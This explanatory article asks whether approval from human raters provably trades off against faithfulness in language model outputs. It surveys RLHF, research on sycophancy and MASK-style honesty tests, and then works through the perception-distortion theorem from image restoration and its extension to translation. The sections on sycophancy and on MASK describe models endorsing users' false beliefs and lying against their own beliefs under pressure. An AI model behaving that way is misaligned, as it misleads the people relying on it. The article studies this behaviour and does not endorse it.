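# Is there a provable tradeoff between human approval and faithfulness in AI outputs?

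## How language models are trained on human ratings, and what sycophancy is

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Chatbot developers train these models partly on human ratings. People compare replies, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Many researchers think this training promotes sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view even though it is false or unsound. If they are right, approval (how highly people rate an output) can conflict with faithfulness (how well the output agrees with what it should report). Researchers have proved that a similar conflict exists in image restoration, between how closely a restored picture matches the original and how much it resembles real pictures in general. This raises the question of whether the conflict in language models can also be proved.

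A teacher tells a chatbot that humans use only ten percent of their brains, says that a talk for parents opens with this fact, and asks whether the opening works. The claim is a myth. The chatbot could reply with agreement, praising the opening and suggesting ways to build on it. It could give a blunt correction, stating only that the claim is false. Or it could give a courteous correction, which adds that the mistake is common and offers a new opening on the same theme. Both corrections are true, but truth alone does not determine which of the three replies the teacher would rate highest, and training on ratings depends on the rating.

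### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply to a prompt. It builds replies from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This random drawing is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce agreement for one teacher and a correction for the next. A policy is a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over replies, and π(y|x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x. Suppose a model's probabilities for the teacher's prompt are 30% for agreement, 40% for a courteous correction and 30% for a blunt correction, counting all wordings of each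 type together.

Training on human ratings starts from a model that can already answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, illustrates the step before it. Asked for the capital of France, a model trained only to predict web text might continue with more questions about capitals, while a model also trained on sample answers replies "Paris". For training on ratings, the base model is this second model, before any human has judged its replies.

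Raters then see two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Some interfaces use a five-point preference scale and others use an eight-point scale, which does not allow ties, but developers usually keep only which reply the rater preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred reply is only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

To turn these choices into a number, developers fit a reward model, usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single score r(x, y) for a reply. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

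$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. In a hypothetical example, raters choose agreement over courteous correction 62% of the time and courteous correction over blunt correction 73% of the time. Scores of 1 for agreement, 0.5 for courteous correction and −0.5 for blunt correction reproduce both figures, and they predict that raters would choose agreement over blunt correction 82% of the time.

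Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then adjusts the policy to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) over replies drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows when the new one often produces replies that the base model would almost never give. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a fitted approximation of human judgement, and a policy optimised too far against it produces text that reads badly despite scoring well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this notation, in which a larger β means stronger optimisation. Lambert instead multiplies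 the penalty by β, so a larger value keeps the policy closer to the base model.

If training could find the exact optimum, the result would have a simple form: the new probability of each reply is its old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that the total is one. Best-of-N reaches a similar place without any training. The software draws N replies from the base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Applied to the invented numbers above, the two procedures give these probabilities:

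| Reply | Base model | RLHF, β = 1 | RLHF, β = 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 30% | 49% | 76% | 76% |
| Courteous correction | 40% | 40% | 23% | 23% |
| Blunt correction | 30% | 11% | 1% | 1% |

Raters preferred agreement 62% of the time, but the resulting policy agrees 76% of the time, and more than 99% of the time with sixteen draws instead of four. The procedure has no built-in bias toward agreement. Swapping the top two scores, so that courteous correction gets 1 and agreement gets 0.5, raises courteous correction to 85% and lowers agreement to 14% at β = 3. The optimiser amplifies whatever scores highest, so the result depends largely on what raters prefer. Experiments have found that raters prefer agreement in some settings.

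RLHF is one of several training stages in current practice. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Human preferences mostly shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. The teacher's question has a true answer, but no program is available to check the reply, so judging it is left to human raters.

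### What the word sycophancy covers

Research on language models defines sycophancy by behaviour, regardless of motive. Shapira and colleagues measure it using prompts that convey a false belief, either stated ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied by the framing, as when a user asks why so-called experts lie about the climate. A(x, y) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly reply y to prompt x endorses that belief. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over such prompts and the policy's replies to them. For the teacher's prompt alone, it is 0.30 before training and 0.76 after training at β = 3.

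This definition is meant to exclude errors that a model makes without any cue from the user. The average alone doesn't exclude them, because a model that had learned the ten-percent myth would repeat it to anyone and still score as sycophantic. To distinguish sycophancy from ordinary error, an experimenter also needs the model's reply to a neutral version of the question.

Other researchers use "sycophancy" far more broadly. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the output caters to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through framing, tone and omission. They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The table lists the eight resulting types, with the number of papers that cover each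 and the mean rating of one matching behaviour from the survey.

| Type | Papers | Behaviour in the survey | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual position, open | 44 | Drops a correct answer after pushback | 2.13 |
| Opinion, open | 30 | Shifts to the user's side of a personal conflict | 1.34 |
| User's traits, open | 12 | Unwarranted praise | 1.74 |
| User's emotions, open | 11 | Affirms feelings whether or not that is appropriate | 1.40 |
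| Factual position, implicit | 11 | No direct match (type: leaves a false premise uncorrected) | – |
| Opinion, implicit | 16 | Selects information that supports the user's opinion | 1.75 |
| User's traits, implicit | 1 | Deferential language | 0.21 |
| User's emotions, implicit | 5 | Omits feedback that could hurt | 0.39 |

Almost all the experts (94%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, though this is less striking because recruitment began with people who publish on the subject. They agreed less about what counts as sycophantic. The group's average ratings were very stable (reliability 0.96, where 1 is perfect), but the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, so one researcher's idea of sycophancy is a poor guide to another's. Tests of sycophancy also give conflicting results. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether models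 give in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, while ELEPHANT, which focuses on personal advice and validation, ranks Gemini as the least.

Only some of these behaviours can be scored against a correct answer. Ye and colleagues list ten kinds of test for eliciting sycophancy, and four always have a correct answer: asking a model to build on a faulty proof or false claim, pressing it towards a desired result in an analysis, misdescribing an image or recording to it, and exposing it to another model's wrong answer. Two never have one, because the user either only signals a political or social identity or asks for open-ended advice. Whether the other four have one depends on the content; these include challenging an answer and asking for feedback on a poem the user claims to love. Where there is no correct answer, researchers use other standards,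 such as how human advisers respond or how far an ideally rational reasoner would change its view on hearing the user's opinion. These standards are defensible, but they measure departure from a norm, so a claim that approval trades off against truth has to rest on the cases with a correct answer.

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found that none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies. They also object that a common test, asking a model "Are you sure?" and counting reversals, does not distinguish catering to the user from giving an answer that was unstable anyway. A questionnaire for measuring human perceptions of sycophancy has since appeared, but most tests of sycophancy record only faithfulness, so they cannot show how much false agreement increases approval.

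### Faithful to what, and approved in which sense

An output can be faithful to the truth, to a source text that it is supposed to report, or to the model's own belief. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a football example in which these differ. A player scores an onside goal, and the linesman correctly reports it as onside. The referee, wrongly convinced that the linesmen take bribes, discounts the report and rules the goal offside. If the linesman's report stands in for a source text, the ruling is faithful to the referee's belief but contradicts both the source and the facts. If the referee had announced "onside" without believing it, the announcement would have been true but dishonest. If a linesman makes a mistake and a trusting referee follows him, the ruling matches the report and the referee's belief but is false.

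Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed. As a workable substitute, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood, provided the answer stays consistent across related questions. The researchers ask each question neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. They then compare the model's belief with its output under a prompt that rewards a false statement, such as a request for a misleading press release. A mismatch between statement and belief counts as a lie, and a mismatch between belief and fact counts as an inaccuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power spent on training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). These figures don't measure sycophancy today, because the models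 date from early 2025 or before and the test applies many kinds of pressure besides the wish to please. They do show that progress on one kind of faithfulness need not bring progress on another. In the teacher's case, if a model rejects the myth when asked neutrally but praises the opening, its praise is unfaithful to both its own belief and the facts.

Approval is just as ambiguous. It can mean the average rating people give a reply, say on a scale from 1 to 5, or the chance that a rater prefers the reply to another one. These two measures can rank the same replies in opposite orders. Suppose every rater gives the courteous correction a 4, while 60% give agreement a 5 and the other 40%, who know the claim is a myth, give it a 1. Agreement then averages 3.4, below the correction's 4, but wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model fitted to the comparisons would score agreement above the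 correction, and one fitted to the ratings would do the reverse.

Approval can also mean that a judge cannot tell whether a person or a machine produced an output. Whether an output passes this test has little to do with whether the judge likes it. People often write rude and mistaken replies, so a machine's reply of that kind may pass easily, while a flawless one may be recognised as machine-made. Passing also depends on the whole distribution of a model's outputs. If a model returned the same excellent paragraph to every teacher, that paragraph would soon be recognisable. The image theorem concerns approval in roughly this sense, whereas RLHF uses ratings and comparisons.

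### The question

Given a set of prompts, one meaning of approval and one object of faithfulness, every policy has an approval score and a faithfulness score. The frontier is the set of attainable score pairs where neither score can improve unless the other gets worse. If one policy scores highest on both, the frontier is a single point and there is no tradeoff. For the teacher's prompt, there would be no tradeoff if people rated the courteous correction at least as highly as anything else the model could produce.

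The conflict between approval and faithfulness could be a mathematical necessity, a result of how ratings are collected, or only a tendency of current models. If it is a necessity, no policy can get the highest score on both, however developers train it. Any proof of this rests on assumptions, and a proof that assumes raters prefer agreement shows what follows from that preference but doesn't show that the preference is inevitable. If the conflict results from how ratings are collected, different or better-informed raters would remove it. Lambert mentions that it is still undecided whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. The teacher, who has already written a talk around the myth, might rate the three replies quite differently than a neurologist would. If the conflict is only a tendency of current models, the same raters, judging as they do now, would already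 give their highest ratings to some faithful reply that these models too seldom produce.

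## The proof that image restoration cannot be both accurate and realistic

An image restoration program receives a damaged image, such as a noisy photograph or one shrunk to a quarter of its width, and estimates the original. The damage destroys information, so many different originals could have produced the same damaged image. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a program facing such damage generally cannot both come as close as possible to the originals and produce outputs that nobody can tell from real images.

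### Two ways to measure a restoration

The original X is a random draw from the distribution p_X of natural images. The damage turns X into an observation Y, and the program draws a restoration X̂ from a distribution p(X̂|Y). If the program always gives the same output for the same observation, this distribution puts all its probability on one image. The program's only information about X is Y, so X̂ and X are independent given Y. The damage is non-invertible, meaning that at least some observations could have come from more than one original.

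Distortion is the average dissimilarity between an original image X and its restoration X̂, written E[Δ(X, X̂)]. The function Δ can be squared error, a penalty of 1 for any mistake, or a comparison of features inside a neural network. It only has to be non-negative, and zero when the two images are identical.

Perceptual quality instead depends on how close the distribution of all restorations is to the distribution of all natural images. Blau and Michaeli measure it with an index d(p_X, p_X̂), where d is a divergence, a quantity that is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. A lower index means better perceptual quality. The index does not depend on which restoration belongs to which original. A program that ignored the observation and output random natural photographs would therefore have an index of zero but high distortion.

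The index has a direct link to real-or-fake tests. Suppose a judge sees either a real image or a restored one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. A judge who knows both distributions and uses the best possible rule succeeds with probability

$$p_{\text{success}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\, d_{\text{TV}}(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

Here d_TV is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical and even the best judge can only guess which one an image came from, to 1, when they don't overlap.

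Human judges may do worse than this ideal one, so an index of zero is a very strict standard. *What makes an image realistic?* (2024) points out that this standard corresponds to an observer who sees an endless stream of examples, while most real viewers see one or a few. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) proposes scoring how atypical each single output is and limiting the average score. A single output can be enough to reveal a fake. For example, when people invent a sequence of coin tosses, its longest run of heads or tails is usually too short.

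### Why the most accurate output can look wrong

Blau and Michaeli illustrate the problem with a single number in place of an image. The number, X, is −1, 0 or 1, and the observation Y is X plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Suppose the three values have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, and that distortion is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. The rule with the lowest distortion outputs whichever value is most probable given Y.

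With these probabilities, that rule never outputs 0. Even when Y is exactly 0, the value 0 fits the observation best, but 1 and −1 are each twice as common, which outweighs the better fit. The rule therefore outputs 1 for every positive observation and −1 for every negative one. The same happens whenever 1 and −1 are each more than about 1.65 times as common as 0. This is equivalent to log(p₁/p₀) > 1/2, where p₁ is the probability of 1 (and of −1) and p₀ is the probability of 0.

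This rule is wrong 32.7% of the time, the lowest error rate possible. Its outputs are half 1 and half −1, so their total variation distance from the originals is 0.2. A judge who calls every 0 real and everything else restored is right 60% of the time. To get the proportions right, the program can output 0 whenever the observation lies within 0.37 of zero. Its outputs then follow the 40-20-40 split and the judge can do no better than guess, but the error rate rises to 35.4%. No rule with the right proportions has a lower error rate, so accuracy and realism conflict in this task, though only slightly.

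Minimising expected squared error causes a different defect. It produces the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible originals weighted by their probability given Y. In the example, this mean always lies strictly between −1 and 1 and almost never equals a value that X can take, so a judge could recognise almost every output as restored. Likewise, the average of several sharp images is usually blurry.

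Blau and Michaeli demonstrate both defects on images they built from 100 small tiles, drawn from 54,000 handwritten digits and 5,400 blanks, and then added noise to. Minimising squared error gave blurry digits. Choosing the most probable tile gave more blanks as the noise grew, because the prior probability of a blank is 1 in 11, while that of each particular digit image is 1 in 59,400.

The conflict disappears if X is never 0 and is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The most accurate rule still outputs 1 for positive observations and −1 for negative ones, but its outputs now have exactly the same distribution as the originals. The rule therefore has both the lowest possible distortion and perfect perceptual quality, even though the damage has destroyed enough information to make it wrong 15.9% of the time.

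This match depends on 1 and −1 being equally likely. If 1 has a probability of 60% and −1 has 40%, the most accurate rule outputs 1 about 61.6% of the time. Theorem 1 of Blau and Michaeli extends the result to every distortion measure, provided the damage is non-invertible and only one program minimises distortion. Even if that program's outputs have the right distribution, an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities of originals and observations can break the match.

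The output with the lowest expected distortion for an observation depends only on which originals are likely given that observation, not on how often the observation occurs. Making some observations more common and others rarer therefore changes the distributions of originals and outputs, but not the program that minimises distortion. The two distributions stay equal under every such change only if the program uses posterior sampling, which draws each possible original with the probability that it is the true one. But posterior sampling can produce many images for the same observation, so it minimises distortion only if all those images tie for the lowest expected distortion. A program that output only some of them would then do equally well, which contradicts the proof's assumption that only one program minimises distortion.

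Theorem 2 covers tasks in which several programs tie for the lowest distortion. Ties can arise when Δ compares features of a neural network that discard part of the picture, so that different images count as the same. At least one of the tied programs then has the wrong output distribution. This is a weak result, because another may have the right distribution. Together, the two theorems mean that developers cannot count on minimising distortion to produce realistic images, although some tasks may have no conflict between accuracy and realism.

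### The frontier

To describe what is attainable in a given task, Blau and Michaeli define the perception-distortion function:

$$P(D) = \min_{\hat X\,:\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)] \le D} \; d(p_X, p_{\hat X})$$

P(D) is the best perceptual index that any program can reach with distortion of at most D. By Theorem 3, P(D) never increases as D grows, and it is convex if d is convex in its second argument. This condition means that mixing two output distributions never gives a worse index than the average of their two indices. Most common divergences meet it, including total variation and the KL divergence. The theorem holds for every distortion measure Δ.

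The first half of Theorem 3, that the function is non-increasing, follows from the definition alone. Raising D admits more programs and excludes none, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. Similarly, the cheapest flat within ten kilometres of a station never costs more than the cheapest within five, even if price and distance are unrelated. The function is also non-increasing and convex in the balanced task above, where it is zero everywhere and no conflict exists.

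Accuracy and realism conflict only if P(D) is above zero at D_min, the lowest distortion any program can reach. Every program that reaches D_min then has imperfect perceptual quality. In the example with the 40-20-40 split, P(D) is 0.2 at a distortion of 0.327 and falls to zero at 0.354. Theorem 3 does not establish whether P(D_min) is above zero, which depends on the task and the distortion measure.

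If accuracy and realism conflict, the tradeoff between them follows a convex curve. Consider a program that tosses a fair coin for each image to decide whether to run a program that is optimal at distortion D₁ or one that is optimal at D₂. The combined program's distortion is at most the average of D₁ and D₂. Its outputs are an even mixture of the two programs' outputs, so its index is at most the average of P(D₁) and P(D₂). The best program at that level of distortion has an index at least as low. The same argument works for a biased coin, so the curve never rises above a straight line between two of its points.

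A convex curve that starts above zero and eventually reaches zero must fall all the way in between, so over that whole range, better perceptual quality requires more distortion. The curve is steepest where distortion is lowest, so a program that is already very accurate gives up a lot of perceptual quality for a small further gain in accuracy. In *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics*, Freirich, Weinberger and Meir (2024) proved that if both sides have only finitely many possible values, the curve consists of straight segments, and the rate of the tradeoff is constant along each one.

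Theorem 4 limits the price of perfect perceptual quality when distortion is squared error. Let D_max be the lowest distortion that a program with an index of zero can have. Then

$$D_{\max} \le 2\,D_{\min}$$

Perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, D_min. Posterior sampling meets this bound and has the right output distribution. Given the observation, the original and the restoration are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared difference between them is twice that distribution's variance. The posterior mean's average squared error is the variance itself, which is D_min. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) extends the theory to compression, where the number of stored bits is a third quantity in the tradeoff. At a given bit rate, perfect perceptual quality again requires at most a doubling of squared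 error.

### A worked case with Gaussian noise

All these quantities have exact values when X is a standard Gaussian variable and Y is X plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. Consider programs that multiply the observation by a constant a. The variance of Y is 2, so the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(X - aY)^2] = 1 - 2a + 2a^2$$

The mean squared error is lowest at a = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. The outputs Y/2 have a variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for the originals, so the restorations cluster too closely around zero. A judge who calls a value restored whenever it lies within 0.83 of zero is right 58% of the time.

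Perfect perceptual quality requires the outputs to have a variance of 1, so a must be 1/√2. The squared error is then 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Posterior sampling also achieves perfect perceptual quality. Given Y, the original has mean Y/2 and variance 1/2, so the program outputs Y/2 plus fresh noise with variance 1/2.

| Program | Variance of outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Y/2, the posterior mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
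| Y/√2 | 1 | 0.586 |
| Posterior sampling | 1 | 1.0 |
| Random draw that ignores Y | 1 | 2.0 |

The last three programs in the table all have a perfect index, but their errors differ widely. The most accurate of them has an error 17% above the minimum, much less than the doubling that Theorem 4 allows.

Blau and Michaeli solved this case only for programs of the form aY, which leaves open whether some other program could do better. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, settled the question with a formula for the whole frontier. They use squared error as the distortion and the Wasserstein-2 distance as the perceptual index. To compute this distance, one pairs up draws from the two distributions so that the average squared difference within pairs is as small as possible, and then takes the square root. The lowest distortion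 possible with an index of at most P is

$$D(P) = D^* + \left[\max(P^* - P,\, 0)\right]^2$$

D* is the squared error of the posterior mean, and P* is the distance between the distribution of posterior means and the distribution of originals. The formula holds for any distributions with finite variances.

In the Gaussian case, D* is 0.5. For two Gaussian distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations, so P* is 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293. At P = 0 the formula gives

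$$D(0) = \frac{1}{2} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 = 2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.586$$

No program of any kind can therefore match the distribution of the originals with a lower squared error than Y/√2.

The formula follows from the fact that the squared error of any restoration is D* plus its average squared distance from the posterior mean. To reach perfect perceptual quality with the least added error, a method must therefore shift the posterior means as little as possible while making their distribution match that of real images. The Wasserstein-2 distance measures this minimum shift. For an intermediate index, the output with the least error is a weighted average of the posterior mean and the fully shifted output.

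The extra squared error grows with the square of the reduction in the index, so the first reductions add little error. In the Gaussian case, halving the index from 0.293 to 0.146 raises the squared error from 0.5 to 0.521, while removing the other half raises it to 0.586. Freirich and colleagues also show that posterior sampling often has a higher squared error than perfect perceptual quality requires. Recent work on restoration still builds on these results. For example, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses the 2021 formula to describe the optimal curve.

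### What happens with real algorithms

Nobody can compute the frontier exactly for natural photographs, since p_X is unknown. Blau and Michaeli instead compared 16 existing algorithms for super-resolution, which enlarges a small image while filling in plausible detail. Each algorithm enlarged the same test photographs fourfold. The researchers estimated perceptual quality with NIQE, an automatic score for how far an image departs from the statistics of natural images, and measured distortion in six ways.

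In all six plots of distortion against NIQE, the corner for low distortion and high perceptual quality was empty. The algorithms with the best perceptual quality had a root-mean-square error nearly √2 times that of the most accurate ones, or nearly twice the squared error. The empty corner does not by itself show that the region is unattainable, since better algorithms might reach it later, but it is what one would expect from the theorem. It appeared even with distortion measures that researchers had designed to agree with human vision.

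Blau and Michaeli compare algorithms without choosing between the two goals. They say that one algorithm dominates another if it has both lower distortion and better perceptual quality. An algorithm is admissible within a group if no other member dominates it. Admissible algorithms are the closest in their group to the frontier, but a new algorithm could dominate all of them.

Researchers used to validate a distortion measure by checking that images with less distortion also got higher ratings from people. The plots show that this correlation holds far from the frontier but reverses near it. A poor algorithm can improve by recovering more of the true detail, which makes its output both closer to the original and more natural. Near the frontier, little improvement of that kind is left, and algorithms differ mainly in how they balance the two goals, so those with less distortion have worse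 perceptual quality. SRGAN, a 2017 algorithm, did very well in human ratings although all the tested distortion measures ranked it poorly.

SRGAN belongs to a family of methods that let a developer target different points along the frontier. The developer trains one network to restore images and a second to tell the restorations from real images. The first network's training penalty is its distortion plus λ times a penalty for outputs that the second network identifies as restorations. As Blau and Michaeli raised λ from 0 to 0.3 on the noisy digits, the outputs gradually changed from blurry and accurate to sharp and less accurate. One of these networks had the same squared error as the rule that picks the most probable tile but far better perceptual quality, so that rule was well away from the frontier.

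Averaging can replace some of this training. Freirich and colleagues blended the outputs of EDSR, an accurate algorithm, with those of ESRGAN, a realistic one, in various proportions. The blends came closer to the estimated frontier than the 12 algorithms in the comparison. One blend had a better perceptual index than a version of SRGAN and almost the same root-mean-square error (18.15 against 18.09).

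Competitions have since adopted evaluation on both accuracy and perceptual quality. *The 2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution* (Blau, Mechrez and colleagues, 2018) scored 21 teams on the two jointly, and a study of human opinions confirmed that the entries improved on earlier methods. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranks 31 teams separately on accuracy and on a perceptual score.

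The 2026 rankings contain both patterns of correlation. The teams placed second to ninth on the perceptual score were the eight least accurate teams. Among the teams that aimed for accuracy, the two scores tended to rise together. The teams placed second and third on accuracy came tenth and twelfth on the perceptual score, while those placed 20th to 22nd on accuracy took the last three places on the perceptual score.

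One team, SamsungAICamera, came first in both rankings. It may have entered different images in the two tracks, but winning both with a single set would still be compatible with the theorem. It would mean that this team's algorithm dominated all the others, so the others had not reached the frontier. The sizes of the errors also suggest that other teams fell short of it. The challenge measures accuracy in decibels, and doubling the squared error lowers the score by about 3 decibels. The eight realistic but inaccurate teams were 8 to 12 decibels behind the winner, a far larger loss than perfect perceptual quality requires under Theorem 4. The comparison is only approximate, because the perceptual score is not a divergence between distributions. Two of its six components, LPIPS and DISTS, compare each output with its original, so the score partly rewards accuracy.

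### A judge who also sees the damaged image

The judge in the real-or-fake test sees only the output. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, consider a judge who also sees the damaged image, and has to tell a pair of original and observation from a pair of restoration and observation. Their perceptual index compares the distributions of X and X̂ separately for each observation and then averages the results:

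$$D_v(X, \hat X \mid Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[D_v\left(p_{X|Y=y},\; p_{\hat X|Y=y}\right)\right]$$

The conditional index is much stricter than the earlier one, which can be zero for many programs, as the Gaussian case shows. The conditional index is zero only if, for practically every observation, the program's outputs follow the distribution of possible originals, which is the definition of posterior sampling. The program Y/√2 satisfies a judge who sees only outputs, but a judge who also knows Y can compute the program's output and so recognise it. Under the conditional index, the lowest squared error with perfect perceptual quality in the Gaussian case is 1.0 instead of 0.586. More generally, perfect perceptual quality now requires exactly twice the minimum squared error, which Theorem 4 gives as an upper limit under the earlier index.

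Cohen and colleagues are mainly interested in hallucinations, which are realistic details that the original does not contain. They measure uncertainty instead of distortion, using the entropy power of the error X̂ − X given the observation. Entropy describes how widely a random quantity spreads, and entropy power expresses that spread as a variance. For a single Gaussian number, entropy power equals the variance. Unlike squared error, entropy power does not change if a program adds the same constant to every output, because that shift is perfectly predictable.

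The inherent uncertainty of a restoration task is the entropy power of the original given the observation. It measures how much information the damage has destroyed, and no program can have less uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues prove that a program with perfect perceptual quality, in the conditional sense, has at least twice the inherent uncertainty. With posterior sampling, the original and the restoration are independent draws from the same distribution given the observation, and the error is the difference between them. By a standard inequality in information theory, the entropy power of that difference is at least the sum of the two draws' entropy powers, which is twice the inherent uncertainty. For Gaussian distributions it is exactly twice.

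In the Gaussian case, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5, so the uncertainty rises to 1.0 at perfect realism. Cohen and colleagues calculate the values in between for programs that output the posterior mean plus some noise, using a symmetric version of the KL divergence as the index. At an index of 0.25, the uncertainty is 0.625. Again, most of the increase comes close to perfect realism.

The minimum of twice the inherent uncertainty applies only when the outputs must look right to someone who can compare them with the damaged image. The program Y/√2 always gives the same output for the same observation, so the only uncertainty in its error is the uncertainty about the original, which is 0.5. It has perfect perceptual quality by the outputs-only index, yet it adds no uncertainty.

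For indices above zero, Cohen and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence, to derive bounds on the lowest possible uncertainty. The factor that multiplies the inherent uncertainty falls from two towards one as the permitted index grows. They conclude that the conflict is more severe for images with more pixels, but this is partly due to how they state the comparison. The factor depends only on the index divided by the number of dimensions, so adding pixels while holding the total index fixed leaves less room for deviation in each pixel.

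They also tested algorithms for super-resolution and for inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture. None combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. These experiments test the theorem only indirectly, since entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images. The researchers calculated an upper bound on uncertainty from the spread of the errors, and measured perceptual quality with automatic image scores instead of the conditional divergence. When they estimated entropy and divergence directly on patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the super-resolution algorithms showed the same pattern.

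## Whether rater approval meets the assumptions of the image theorem

The image theorem would apply to sycophancy if answering a user were a kind of restoration task. That argument needs five premises:

1. The truth corresponds to the original image, and the prompt, together with whatever else the model knows, corresponds to the damaged image.
2. This evidence leaves the truth uncertain.
3. Approval measures how close the model's outputs are to a fixed distribution of real examples.
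4. That closeness depends on all the outputs taken together, not on the outputs for each prompt.
5. Falsehood is a form of distortion.

If all five assumptions held, a model that made as few false statements as possible would generally not get the highest possible approval. Nobody appears to have published this argument about sycophancy. The closest published work applies the theorem to machine translation.

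### Truth as the original, falsehood as distortion

The theorem's only requirement for the original X and the observation Y is that they have a joint distribution, so it is enough that someone could draw questions at random. For the teacher's prompt, X would be the correct verdict on the ten-percent claim, and Y would be the prompt plus everything the model retains from training. Distortion could be 1 when a reply endorses the wrong verdict and 0 otherwise.

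In image restoration, an original photograph is both the thing to recover and an example of a real photograph. A verdict is not an example of human writing, so the argument also needs a collection of real replies, and people's replies are sometimes false. If 20% of the people who answer such teachers repeat the myth, a model can match human replies perfectly only by repeating it 20% of the time, even if it could answer correctly. This conflict comes from errors in the examples, whereas the conflict in image restoration comes from lost information.

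A measure that only checks the verdict also creates ties. It gives courteous and blunt corrections the same score, so many policies share the lowest distortion. Only Blau and Michaeli's weaker Theorem 2 then applies, so some of the tied policies may match the distribution of real replies. For example, if all the real replies were true and the model knew the answer, it could use each wording of the correction exactly as often as people do. Its replies would then be perfectly truthful and indistinguishable from a person's.

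### The transfer to translation

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) extend the image theorem to translation in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*. They measure a system's accuracy by comparing each translation with the source text, a human translation or both. They define its naturalness as −D(Q, R), where Q is the distribution of all the system's translations, R is a reference distribution of text in the target language, and D is a divergence. The developer chooses R. Text originally written in the target language may be a better standard than human translations, which often have a recognisable style of their own.

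Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach with naturalness of at least N. Flamich and colleagues prove that A(N) never rises as N grows, and that it is concave if D is convex in its first argument. The proofs work as they do for images and, like those, do not show that accuracy and naturalness ever conflict.

For that, Flamich and colleagues use a separate argument. The most accurate system produces a distribution of translations, Q*, and is perfectly natural only if R equals Q*. But Q* depends on the source language and on which texts people translate, whereas natural German should be the same whether the source was English or Japanese. An exact match would therefore be a coincidence. This argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish how large the conflict is. The researchers expect a mild conflict between similar languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, and a stronger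 one between German and Japanese. They also prove a counterpart of Theorem 1 for when R is the distribution of human translations.

When the developer can choose R freely, a conflict can arise even if no information is lost. Flamich and colleagues give the example of translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett", which makes clear that the teacher is a woman. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but omits this fact, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. Their theory doesn't measure the naturalness of a single sentence, since English speakers do occasionally say "my female teacher". But a system that always translated "Lehrerin" this way would be recognizable because it used the phrase too often.

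To estimate the frontier, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash produce 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence. They then picked the translation with the best weighted sum of an accuracy score and a naturalness score, the latter based on the probability another language model assigned to the text. Varying the weights traced a falling, concave curve, as the theorem predicts. The informative result is that the two scores favoured different candidates. Choosing by weighted sums produces such a curve whenever they do, so the curve's shape supports the theorem less than it seems to.

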